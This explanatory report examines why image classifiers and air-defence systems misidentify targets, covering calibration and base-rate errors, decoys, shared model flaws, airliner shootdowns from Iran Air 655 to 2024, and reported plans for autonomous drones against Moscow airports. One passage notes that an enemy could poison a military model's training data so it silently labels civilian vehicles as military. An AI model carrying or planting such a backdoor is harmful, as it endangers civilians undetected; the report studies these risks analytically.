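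Shaya's work is a single-author preprint, but the official results Shaya quotes for other networks on the same task range from 12.9% to 33.6%, so the collapse is not limited to one set-up. Pretraining on about 180,000 radar images did not prevent it either, as a network pretrained this way reached 16.8%.

Reliance on background makes it hard to interpret one promising test of whether a network can tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Liu and colleagues combined their 40 civilian types with MSTAR's ten military ones, but the two sets of images come from different radars, countries and decades. A network could separate them by those differences and still confuse an ambulance with a troop carrier parked next to it.

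Changes in viewing angle similarly reduce accuracy. Shaya trained networks on radar images taken at certain depression angles (how steeply the radar points down) and tested them at others. Networks trained at a single angle correctly identified between 83% and 89% of vehicles at that angle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help, though Shaya used only 230 images per vehicle type, and a larger set might give a different result.

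Armies usually have reference images of some vehicles from more angles than others. To imitate this, Shaya left ten types out of the training images at one angle but kept the other 30. With a gap of 45 degrees, the network correctly identified the ten types in only 9.0% of images, compared with 22.4% when the training images included no types at that angle. It assigned 89.5% of the images to one of the 30 types included at that angle, while random guessing would have assigned 75%. The network had apparently come to associate the angle itself with those 30 types.

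All 40 types in the experiment are civilian, so it doesn't show a classifier mistaking civilian vehicles for military ones. It does suggest that a classifier could make this mistake if an army trained it on images of tanks from every angle but ambulances from only one. Shaya calls the wrong answers confident but reports no confidence scores, so that part of the claim remains untested.

A new sensor can also affect a classifier's accuracy. Liu and colleagues compared methods that use only the strength of the radar echo with methods that also use its phase, the position of the returning wave in its cycle. Using phase helped separate vehicles from their surroundings in unfamiliar places, but these methods lost more accuracy when the angle or the radar settings changed, because phase is more sensitive to both.

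Snow and damage should also make protected sites harder to classify correctly. Snow covers the edges and colours that a network has learned to use, as Maven's poor results in snow suggest. A school that has lost its roof to shelling looks less like the intact schools in a training set and may look more like a wrecked depot.

Maven also had trouble when it was used in a new country. ARI relays an account, from a podcast with Katrina Manson, that the software's image recognition was trained on pictures of Afghanistan. When Americans tried it on refugee movements in Ukraine at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion, it was of little use until they added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. ARI concludes that neither operators nor the system can flag such errors in real time. That seems too strong for a general failure like this one, which people evidently noticed, although a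 wrong label on a single building is much harder to notice.

### What a confidence score of 0.9 is worth

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match its success rate, so that 90% of the labels with a score of 0.9 are right. Ordinary training works against this because it keeps rewarding a higher score for the correct label even after the network gets the label right, which pushes scores on the training images towards 1. New images then tend to get similar scores, although the network is right about them less often.

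Engineers can rescale a classifier's scores to match its results on a test set, but the rescaled scores are reliable only where conditions resemble the test set. They can be wrong where targets are rarer, even if every object looks the same as before. Suppose half the objects in the test set are launchers, and an object that scores 0.9 there has a 90% chance of being one. That score multiplies the odds by nine, from even to nine to one. In the district with 50 targets among 10,000 objects, the odds start at 1 to 199, so the same score raises them to only 9 to 199, which is about a 4% chance that the object is a launcher.

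Rescaling doesn't solve the problem for objects outside the list of classes. Every label the classifier gave the unseen aircraft was wrong, whatever the score, because the right answer was not on the list. Chen and colleagues also found that a better network did not make the scores safer. Replacing an older network with a stronger one raised the share of known aircraft that the system both identified and accepted from 10.1% to 49.5%, but it also raised the share of high-scoring unknown aircraft that the system accepted from 48.4% to 86.9%. The second comparison is not exact, because the two networks give high scores to different photographs, but it gives no reason to expect better models to fix the problem by themselves.

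A system that sends only low-scoring cases to a person would never show an analyst the school it had labeled "barracks, 0.99". Chen and colleagues' own method, which also checks how close the object is to known examples of its supposed class, accepted only 7.1% of the high-scoring unknown aircraft. But it also rejected about 70% of the known ones, which an army might not accept.

### Uses that the image does not show

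More training images, or sharper ones, could reduce all the errors described so far. They can't help when the image doesn't contain the answer.

A group of 100 long two-storey buildings with the same roof and the same kind of yard might contain 90 schools and 10 barracks. If the images are identical, the software must give them all the same label, however much it is trained. Labelling them all "school" misses the 10 barracks, and labelling them all "barracks" puts the 90 schools on the target list.

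A network can learn to use small differences between images of barracks and schools, such as the guard post or row of lorries that a barracks may have. But schools in dangerous places have walls and guards too, and lorries deliver their food. These details are only indirect evidence of what a building is for, and they can become outdated after the sensor records them because soldiers can move in or out overnight.

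The labels in the public data sets don't record what an object is used for either. The radar collections label vehicles by model, so a lorry carrying flour gets the same label as an identical lorry carrying shells. Zhou and colleagues cite distinguishing a Boeing 737 from an Airbus A330 as an example of fine recognition. The US Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft is a modified 737, so correctly identifying an aircraft as a 737 might not establish whether it is an airliner.

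### Camouflage, decoys and disguise

Soldiers hide their equipment and set up dummies to draw fire. Zhou and colleagues list camouflage among the conditions that change a vehicle's radar signature, and deliberate interference among the unsolved problems. These tactics make attackers miss targets, but they also create a less obvious risk to bystanders.

In the district with 50 targets, suppose camouflage reduces the share that the detector finds from 95% to 50%. The detector then raises 25 correct alarms, but the 99.5 false ones remain, so only 20% of its alarms are right. The attacker may respond by lowering the score threshold. If that raises the share of targets found to 80% but also raises the false alarm rate from 1% to 3%, the detector produces 40 correct alarms and about 299 false ones, so only 12% of its alarms are right.

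Protecting one object can also redirect a weapon to another. A drone that attacks the highest-scoring object in view will attack the next-highest if somebody hides the first. The sheeting around Zaporizhzhia's propane tanks may save a filling station, but a drone that finds no tank there and keeps searching could find one behind a hospital kitchen. People at the station still have good reason to put up the sheeting. A dummy launcher can also endanger a clinic if soldiers place it nearby, even though the drone attacks what its designers told it to look for.

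Disguise can also cause misidentification more slowly, through retraining. If one army makes its launchers look like civilian lorries, the other will want to add pictures of the disguised launchers to its training data. The retrained classifier is then more likely to mistake ordinary lorries for launchers, which puts lorry drivers at risk.

An enemy with access to the training data could manipulate it. ARI warns that this could make a model consistently label civilian vehicles as military, or the reverse. The software would still run normally, so its operators would see no malfunction.

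### A thousand copies of one model

Soldiers tend to misjudge buildings in different ways. One crew might mistake a clinic for a command post, while the next avoids the error because it has a better view or a more sceptical officer. Copies of one model have identical settings, so they always give the same image the same label, even when that label is wrong.

Suppose 1,000 drones each fly over a different clinic, and the clinics are all built to the same plan. If each drone independently had a 1% chance of mistaking its clinic for a target, the drones would attack about ten clinics. Now suppose the drones all get much the same view, and there is a 1% chance that their shared model mistakes the clinics' design for a target. Then they will most likely attack none, but there is a 1% chance that they attack all 1,000. The average is still ten, so an army that plans around the average would be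 badly unprepared for 1,000 attacks.

Shared errors also make a second detector's alarm weaker evidence. In the example with 147 alarms, a second alarm from a detector with the same accuracy but independent errors would raise the chance that the object is a target from 32% to 98%. A second copy of the same detector, run on the same image, would repeat the first alarm and leave the chance at 32%.

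Two drones running the same model will sometimes disagree, because they rarely see exactly the same image. But separately trained models can also share a weakness. Shaya trained each network three times from different random starts, and it relied on the background every time. Networks of other designs did too. This suggests that the flaw comes from the training data, so manufacturers who buy or copy the same data may end up with the same flaw.

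Different checks on one network can also fail together. Chen and colleagues tried four other published rules for rejecting unknown aircraft, all using the output of the same network. Each rule accepted more than 95% of the high-scoring photographs of unknown aircraft. The four rules' rejections add up to less than 10% of those photographs, so at least 90% must have passed all four.

One advantage of shared errors is that engineers can correct every copy of the model with the same update once somebody has found the object that it misidentifies. Such objects are hard to find when the drones send back no data.

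## How air defences tell an airliner from a threat, and where this has failed

An airliner is easier to identify than a lorry in one respect, because its crew wants it to be recognised. The airline files the route in advance, and the aircraft transmits its identity to controllers by radio. Even so, four shootdowns between 1988 and 2024 killed 802 people aboard airliners. In most of these cases, evidence that the aircraft was civilian was available nearby, but the people who fired either did not have it or misread it. The clearest case of software misidentifying aircraft is from 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down two military jets.

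### From a radar echo to the label "hostile"

An air-defence radar sends out pulses and times the echoes. This gives an object's distance and direction and, on many radars, its height. Software links successive echoes into a track and calculates the object's speed and heading. A track shows that something is there, but not what it is. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, made this point about the Navy's Aegis system in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked, and that people still had to make that judgement.

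The computer gives each track a number so that people at different consoles, or on different ships, can talk about the same object. Units share tracks over data links. When two radars follow one aircraft, software has to match the two tracks, and a mistake can attach one aircraft's label to another. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war and warned that people tend to assume such sharing works routinely, when American forces were far from achieving it.

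Next comes IFF, identification friend or foe. An interrogator sends a coded radio question, and the aircraft's transponder answers it. There are several kinds of question, called modes:

| Mode | Who answers | What a reply shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Military aircraft, without encryption | The aircraft is probably military, though others can imitate the code |
| 3 | Civil and military aircraft, with a code from air traffic control | The aircraft is probably under air traffic control, though an attacker can imitate this too |
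| 4, and its successor 5 | Military aircraft of one alliance, with encryption | The aircraft is almost certainly a friend |

An aircraft that doesn't reply to Mode 4 may be an enemy, but it may also be an airliner, since civil aircraft do not carry Mode 4, or a friendly military aircraft with a faulty transponder or the wrong codes. Suppose 1,000 friendly military aircraft and one enemy fly through an area, 2% of the friendly transponders fail to answer, and the enemy never answers. The crew would get no reply from about 21 aircraft, and about 20 of them would be friendly.

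According to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), Western procedure usually requires someone to identify an aircraft by eye when identification friend or foe (IFF) and other means fail. A fighter pilot can fly closer to look, but a missile crew on the ground usually can't identify an aircraft by eye at night.

Airliners reply to radar interrogations in Mode 3, and most also broadcast ADS-B, which gives their identity, position and altitude to anyone with a cheap receiver. These signals are good evidence of a civil aircraft, but not proof. Crowe argued that an attacker could reply in Mode 3 as camouflage or transmit nothing, as Iranian F-4 fighters had done on 18 April 1988. ADS-B positions come from satellite navigation, so jamming it can make an airliner disappear from ADS-B or appear in the wrong place. Mode 3 avoids this problem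 because the radar itself measures where the reply came from.

Speed, altitude and heading help most when the aircraft is cruising, because an object flying straight at 33,000 feet is unlikely to be a cruise missile or a small drone. Near an airport, an airliner's readings overlap much more with those of a threat, since a departing airliner is low, gaining speed and possibly heading straight for the radar. A trend is more informative than a single reading. An aircraft that has climbed steadily since takeoff doesn't look like one diving to attack, although Crowe pointed out that it could still turn and attack later.

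Flight plans and air corridors show where airliners should be, but flights run late and controllers send them off their planned routes. Knowing that an aircraft is inside a corridor may also do little to identify it when corridors cover much of the area. In the Persian Gulf in 1988, they covered more than half of it.

Some radars can find clues to an aircraft's type in its echo. The spinning blades of a jet engine alter the echo in a pattern that depends on their number and speed, and a radar with fine enough resolution can estimate the aircraft's length. Both methods depend on the viewing angle. A length of 40 metres rules out a cruise missile, but not a military transport. Crews also listen for signals from the aircraft's own radar, which can reveal a fighter's type, but the pilot can switch that radar off.

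Finally, a rule or a person assigns a label. The most important part of this step is often the default label, which a track gets before anybody knows much about it. The legal presumption is that doubtful objects are civilian, but in 1988 the American command in the Gulf told its ships to treat every track that originated in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". An airliner leaving Iran therefore started with a hostile label and kept it until somebody found enough evidence to remove it.

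### Iran Air 655: the crew against its own recordings

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus A300 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Iran used the airport for both airliners and fighters. Seven minutes after the Airbus took off, the ship fired two missiles at it and killed all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis system had recorded the flight from beginning to end, and investigators compared the tapes with the crew's testimony:

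| Cue | Ship's recordings and other flight data | Reports inside the ship |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Mode 3, civil code 6760 | Mode 2, code 1100, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | A continuous climb to 13,500 feet | A descent from about 11,000 feet in the last half-minute before the order to fire |
| Route | Inside a corridor 20 miles wide, 3 or 4 miles from its centre line | A turn out of the corridor into an attack |
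| Schedule | A routine flight, 27 minutes late | No such flight on the timetable |

The IFF error began with the range gate, which sets the distance from which the interrogator accepts replies. The operator placed it over Bandar Abbas as the Airbus left, and he had to move it by hand to keep interrogating the aircraft. The most plausible explanation is that the equipment picked up a Mode 2 reply from a military aircraft on the ground, carried unusually far by the weather. The reply appeared only at the start of the flight, and the ship's main radar system never registered it. The operator still announced an F-14, and the track kept that label from then on.

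The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* adds that the officer coordinating air defence accepted the report because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both codes. He had a sailor check the timetable, but the sailor overlooked the flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones.

The altitude error is harder to explain. The petty officer kept reporting that the aircraft was diving while his display showed it climbing. The officer who passed his reports to the captain had the same figures on his own console but did not check them. He told investigators that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable, not to the data. The large screens the captain was watching could not show live altitude.

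General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, attributed the false reports to stress and to "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are certain of what is happening reject data that don't fit. Later analysts have suggested that a change of track numbers caused them. On this account, the Airbus got a new number when Vincennes and another ship merged their tracks, and its old number went to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who then asked for the altitude under the old number would have been given the American aircraft's altitude.

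The captain also had to consider that the aircraft had not answered warnings. More than half were sent on a military frequency that the Airbus had no equipment to receive. The others were addressed to an unidentified Iranian aircraft flying at 350 knots. That was the Airbus's speed over the ground, but its instruments showed about 300, so the pilots may have thought the ship was calling another aircraft.

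The two senior officers who endorsed the inquiry disagreed about whether the misreadings mattered. Crist thought the last report of a dive might have been pivotal, but Crowe thought this unlikely. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the track would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile" and closing on a ship in the middle of a battle, and the captain would have had to treat it the same way.

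Crowe defended the captain by dismissing the corridor, the IFF code and the climb as inconclusive, but his defence is also a serious criticism of the rules. If he was right, an airliner could have done very little in seven minutes to prove it was civilian.

The frigate USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft, and its data confirmed the climb and the civil code. According to *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, an unofficial account from the Iran Chamber Society, the Sides crew judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before Vincennes fired. If so, a crew under the same standing orders was able to overcome the default label, though Sides was less involved in the gunfight. Iran has never accepted the American account and maintains that the United States shot the aircraft down recklessly.

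### Ukraine International 752: a launcher facing the wrong way

Early on 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, a Boeing 737 of Ukraine International Airlines took off from Tehran. Iranian air defences were on their highest alert for American retaliation. An Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps crew hit the airliner with two missiles from a Tor-M1, a short-range system that carries its radar and missiles on one vehicle. All 176 people on board died. Iran first denied responsibility, then admitted after three days that the crew had mistaken the aircraft for a cruise missile.

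Iran's civil aviation authority later traced the mistake to the Tor's orientation. The crew had moved the vehicle and failed to realign it with north, so every direction on its display was wrong by about 105 degrees. The airliner took off heading 289 degrees, slightly north of west. The error would have made this appear as about 34 degrees, roughly north-east, so an aircraft flying away from its airport would have looked like something approaching Tehran from the south-west.

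According to Iran, the operator then tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. He fired without the permission his orders required.

A wrong heading does not fully explain the misidentification, because misalignment does not change an object's measured height or speed. The airliner was climbing at about 3,000 feet a minute with a ground speed of 275 knots, which is slow for a cruise missile. Its transponder was working until the first missile damaged it. The operator had about 30 seconds between the two launches, so he had some time to recheck the track. Other airliners had left the same airport that morning, so he should have expected more.

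Canada, which lost dozens of citizens, gave the evidence it could obtain to a forensic team. In 2021 the team reported no sign that Iran had planned the shootdown, but it called the official Iranian account misleading and superficial. Iran was in effect investigating its own armed forces, and outsiders could not examine the launcher or question its crew. The 105-degree error that Iran reported is plausible and would produce this kind of mistake, but it has not been independently confirmed.

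### Malaysia Airlines 17: one launcher without the rest of its battery

On 17 July 2014 a missile from a Buk, a Soviet-designed air-defence system, destroyed a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. The Dutch Safety Board identified the weapon in 2015. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian, in their absence, for their part in bringing the launcher to a field held by Russian-backed separatists. The court thought the launcher's crew had probably meant to hit a military aircraft, but nobody has publicly established who the crew members were or what their screens showed.

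A complete Buk battery has a search radar on one vehicle, a command post on another and several launchers. The search radar covers the sky in all directions, and the command post combines its tracks with information from higher headquarters. Each launcher also has its own radar, with a narrower field of view, so that it can keep fighting if it loses contact with the other vehicles. This design is sensible in a war where nearly every aircraft overhead belongs to one air force or the other, but it is dangerous under an international air route because a launcher operating alone can fire without information from the search radar or command post.

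A launcher working alone shows its crew a target's distance, height and speed, and whether it replies to the military identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. Neither an airliner nor a Ukrainian air force transport would have sent the coded reply of a Russian aircraft, so the crew could not have used IFF to distinguish between them.

The aircraft's height and speed gave the crew some evidence of what it was. The Boeing was cruising at 33,000 feet, well above the ceiling of the An-26 propeller transport that separatist forces had shot down three days earlier. But it could also have been a larger military jet such as the Il-76, which Ukraine also flew. To tell an airliner from such a jet, the crew needed information from outside the vehicle, such as a link to a command post with data on civil traffic. Even a public flight-tracking website would have helped, because the Boeing was broadcasting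 its identity.

About 160 airliners crossed eastern Ukraine that day. Ukraine had closed the airspace only up to 32,000 feet, so this one, at 33,000 feet, was flying legally.

### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243: a drone alert and lost navigation

On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 was approaching Grozny, in southern Russia, while Russian forces were trying to stop a Ukrainian drone attack. Fragments of an air-defence missile disabled the aircraft's controls. The pilots flew it across the Caspian Sea, but it crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. Reuters reported that investigators had found a piece of a missile from a Pantsir, a Russian short-range system, in the fuselage.

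About 40 minutes after take-off, the airliner's crew had told controllers that they had lost satellite navigation. The aircraft's ADS-B signal, one of the signals a missile crew could have used to recognise it, disappeared at the same time, almost certainly because of jamming aimed at the drones. Dense fog made it hard to identify anything by eye. The airliner's transponder could still reply to radar interrogation, which doesn't require satellite navigation. It is not publicly known whether the Pantsir crew interrogated the transponder or could have done so.

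It is unclear whether anyone misidentified this aircraft. The air-defence crew may have mistaken it for a drone. An airliner slows down to land, which brings its speed closer to a drone's, though its radar echo is much larger. Or the crew may have fired at a real drone, and the missile exploded when the airliner came near it. In that case the airliner was hit collaterally, and better target identification would not have prevented it.

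In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin admitted that a Russian missile had brought the airliner down by accident, and suggested that the missile had exploded several metres away. That distance doesn't settle the question, since air-defence missiles normally explode near their target instead of hitting it. In April 2026 Russia and Azerbaijan announced a settlement and blamed an unintentional air-defence strike, which fits both explanations.

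### The Patriot in 2003: aircraft that the computer labelled as missiles

In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. They shot down two allied jets in under two weeks because the system classified each one as a missile.

A Royal Air Force Tornado, ZG710, was returning to its base in Kuwait with another Tornado on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they had to cover the many types in use around the world. The Tornado's flight profile met those criteria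 when it began its descent, and a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

Several other things had to fail first:

- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and certain power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification.
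- The battery could have tried Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its crew reached headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider air picture.
- The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. It had covered generic threats, not the particular ones Iraq posed, and had not focused on recognising false alarms.

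The British inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional study, attributes the error to the breadth of the programmed criteria, which let the system take the Tornado for a missile even though the aircraft was flying as one of a pair.

The American account was narrower. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story, reports US Central Command's finding that the transponder's failure led the system to misidentify the aircraft. That finding is accurate but incomplete, because transponders fail in every war and a system that labels aircraft that send no transponder signal as missiles will eventually kill someone.

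On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). The system had misidentified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board cautions that investigators often lacked the data to determine exact causes.

Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of the Patriot, told the Los Angeles Times in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that with Iraq's air force grounded, there was no reason to fire at any aeroplane. This was a sound rule for crews, but it would not have saved either jet, because the crews' screens did not show the jets as aeroplanes.

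When real threats are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can account for a large share of engagements, as it did with the Patriots. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened the areas that Patriots were defending. The batteries engaged all nine, a recall of 100%. They also engaged two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties, so two of the eleven engagements (18%) were wrong. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same share and calls it unacceptable.

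The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft, and recommended more operator control. It also reported that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

Giving operators more control helps only if they have the skills to use it. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened.

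### Friendly fire in 2024 and 2026

Newer equipment has not ended such mistakes. On 21 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was accompanying and narrowly missed another. Seck (2025) reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that the Navy's investigation found the incident was entirely avoidable and followed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

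Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences and said the cause was under investigation (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). In September, Valduga reported that Congressional Research Service data also list the three jets as friendly-fire losses (*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, 2026).

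Early rumours attributed the shootdown of three US F-15s to Patriot missiles, but video of the damage pointed to missiles from another aircraft, according to The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on a US official, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles by mistake while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. If that report is correct, a human pilot chose the targets.

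It was shortly after seven in the morning in Kuwait, so the pilot may have been able to see the F-15Es. It is unclear whether their identification friend or foe (IFF) transponders were on. In *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that silent transponders would not have justified firing without some sign of hostile intent.

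### What better classification would have changed

The Tornado is the clearest case of an aircraft that better classification would have saved. Criteria based on the missiles Iraq actually had might have excluded the Tornado's flight profile, without anyone having to act differently. The same may be true of White's F/A-18, though the public evidence is weaker.

The sensors had recorded Iran Air 655's altitude correctly, and a simple program could have compared it with the spoken reports and warned the captain that the aircraft was climbing. Crowe recommended that designers consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. But if he was right that the captain would have fired anyway, the change that mattered was to the rule that sets the default label, which officers write.

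The Tehran case shows how a better classifier could still fail if the equipment supplying its data was faulty. Suppose the Tor had carried software that matched radar tracks with ADS-B broadcasts. With the display turned by 105 degrees, the airliner's broadcast position would not have matched its radar track, and the software might have counted the apparently missing broadcast as evidence of a threat. A Mode 3 interrogation would have been safer, because an antenna on the same misaligned vehicle would have received the reply from the same apparent direction as the radar echo. A working link to the command centre could also have stopped the launch, if somebody there had known which airliners were departing.

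In eastern Ukraine, a launcher that could read civil transponders would probably have given its crew enough information to hold fire, if they were willing to use it. The same cannot be said of Grozny until it is clear what the Pantsir crew was aiming at, or of the F-15Es until it is clear why the pilot fired.

All four airliners were flying near active air defences, either on routes that authorities had left open or in airspace where civil flights continued despite restrictions. Closing the airspace in time would have protected them, whatever the air defence crews saw on their screens.

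## Autonomous drones at and near working airports

In 2026 Ukraine sent long-range drones near Russian airports to make Russia close the airspace over them. The Atlantic reported on 20 August that Ukrainian officials had first proposed a more dangerous plan, in which drones that found their targets by camera would attack Moscow's airports every night.

### The M&Ms plan

Bereziuk's *Zelensky was offered to hit Moscow airports with swarms of AI drones* summarises what two anonymous sources who knew the plan told The Atlantic. They said officials presented the plan to President Volodymyr Zelensky in the winter. Each drone would carry a map of its route and a photograph of its target, and would compare both with the view from its camera, a form of map matching. Once the software recognised the target, the drone would fly to it and explode without waiting for an operator to confirm. One source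 said that getting through Moscow's air defences would take up to 1,000 drones a night.

According to Meduza's *Zelensky authorized a plan to swarm Moscow’s airports with 1,000 drones*, the plan was meant to close the airports long enough to drive away the foreign airlines that still fly to Moscow, so that members of the Russian elite, unable to travel, would press President Vladimir Putin to return to peace talks. Zelensky feared that other countries would see a hit on a civilian plane as "piracy". RMF24's *Operacja „M&Ms”. Chcieli odciąć Moskwę od świata* recounts that the planners suggested warning airlines to move their aircraft out of Moscow first. Zelensky let preparations continue until July, when he dismissed Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister who had led them.

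An official in the presidential office called the story "complete nonsense". He said Ukraine had long tried to close Russian airports but had no long-range weapons accurate enough to attack them without significant risk to civilians. A comment by Fedorov makes the denial hard to believe. The Atlantic had explained the code name M&Ms as a reference to many small, nearly identical drones. According to Newsbomb's *Η επιχείρηση «M&Ms»*, Fedorov replied that the name came from the sweets he had handed out at the meeting where officials discussed the plan. If Newsbomb reported his words accurately, the minister in charge has confirmed that officials discussed such a plan, though not how far it got.

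These drones might not count as autonomous weapons. If the photograph shows one particular fuel tank, a person has chosen the target and the drone is closer to a cruise missile. If it shows an example of what to look for, such as a type of aircraft, the drone selects the target itself. The Atlantic described drones that would search for targets on their own, which suggests that the drones would do the selecting, but a photograph of "the target" suggests that a person would.

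### The campaign since 1 September

On 1 September Zelensky warned airlines and insurers that Russian airspace was becoming completely unsafe, and said Ukraine did not threaten "a single civilian aircraft". Simon Shuster, who wrote the Atlantic story, said the next day that one of his sources had confirmed that this was the start of M&Ms. Hromadske's *Ukraine has begun M&M's drone operation targeting Russian air travel* notes that neither Zelensky nor Shuster said whether the operation would still use AI-guided drones.

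Six weeks later Zelensky had still not approved the original plan, according to Meduza's *How far will Ukraine go to disrupt Russian air travel?* (2026), which relays Shuster's next article. Ukraine had already tried out a few of the new drones in mid-September, against targets in the occupied part of the Donetsk region. Summaries of the article differ on whether any had flown against an airport. UNN's *UAVs with AI control will bypass air defense systems* says Ukraine had not used them against airports. TV3's *Ukrainos operacija „M&Ms“* says only that Ukraine had not done so in large numbers, which does not rule out a few trial flights.

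The attacks have since grown. Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, counted 355 drones flying towards the city on the night of 24 November, according to Meduza's *355 Ukrainian drones flew toward Moscow overnight* (2026). The city's news channel Moscow 24 reported his count of 520 from the evening of 2 December. Both figures come from one side, and neither includes information on how the drones navigated. As of early December 2026, there was no public evidence that an autonomous drone had attacked an airport. Such evidence would be hard to get from drones that fly without a radio link.

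### Three dangers to an airliner

An airliner near an airport under attack can come to harm in three ways, and misidentification plays a different part in each.

| Danger | Who or what might misidentify the airliner | Effect of closing the airspace |
|---|---|---|
| A drone hits an airliner that is parked or taxiing | The drone's software, if it takes the airliner for its target | None, unless the aircraft have left |
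| A drone collides with an airliner in flight | Nobody | Prevents it once the sky is clear |
| The defender shoots at an airliner | The missile crew, its software or a fighter pilot | Prevents it once the sky is clear |

A strike on a parked plane may not involve misidentification. The Russian state broadcaster Vesti, citing the German newspaper Die Zeit, reported that a drone carrying explosives struck the wing of a Ukrainian cargo plane at Leipzig airport, in Germany, on 4 August 2026, but the charge didn't go off. Die Zeit noted that aircraft usually carry fuel in their wings. If the account is right, somebody probably chose the plane on purpose. Debris can also cause damage where nobody aimed. In October, parts of a Ukrainian drone that Russian forces had shot down reportedly fell on Sochi airport and set fire to an administrative building.

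A drone can collide with an airliner in flight without identifying anything as a target. If it crosses an approach path on its way to a refinery, it may have no way to detect an airliner, and the pilots are unlikely to see something so small in time. The risk rises with the number of drones, as a rough calculation shows. If 30 drones are spread at random through a block of air 100 kilometres long, 100 wide and 3 high, there is one drone per 1,000 cubic kilometres. An airliner that would hit anything within a front of 40 by 5 metres sweeps through 0.02 cubic kilometres in a flight of 100 kilometres, so its chance of a collision is 0.02 / 1,000, or one in 50,000. With 1,000 drones in the same block, the chance rises to about one in 1,500. The true risk could be far higher if the drones are heading for an airport, because they then converge on the same small area as the airliners.

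Norway's prime minister said a drone had almost hit Zelensky's plane as it was about to take off from Moldova on 8 September. A Ukrainian official on board thought the drone was Russian and jet-powered. *Drone almost struck Zelenskiy’s plane, says Ukraine* (Irish Times, 2026) also gives the Moldovan account that the drone exploded some 160 kilometres from the airport. The drone may have passed closer earlier in its flight, but neither the prime minister nor the official gave a distance.

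Air defences can hit an airliner because they misidentify it, as happened over the Persian Gulf in 1988 and Tehran in 2020, or because a missile aimed at a real drone explodes beside it, which remains a possible explanation for the Grozny case. Drone alarms create the conditions for both errors because crews are nervous, targets are small and airliners leave their usual paths. *Drone Alerts Are Disrupting Flights Across Russia. Foreign Airlines Keep Flying Anyway* (Beardsworth, 2026) describes an Air Serbia flight that circled over Moscow several times during an alarm before it landed. Such a flight could look suspicious to an air-defence crew without a link to air traffic control.

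A better image classifier on Ukraine's drones could prevent some strikes on parked airliners, but it would not stop Russian missile crews from making a mistake that might kill far more people.

### Why airports are hard for image-guided weapons

Map matching suits much of an airport because runways are long, straight and easy to find from above, and terminals stay in place. It is less suited to targeting aircraft, which move around.

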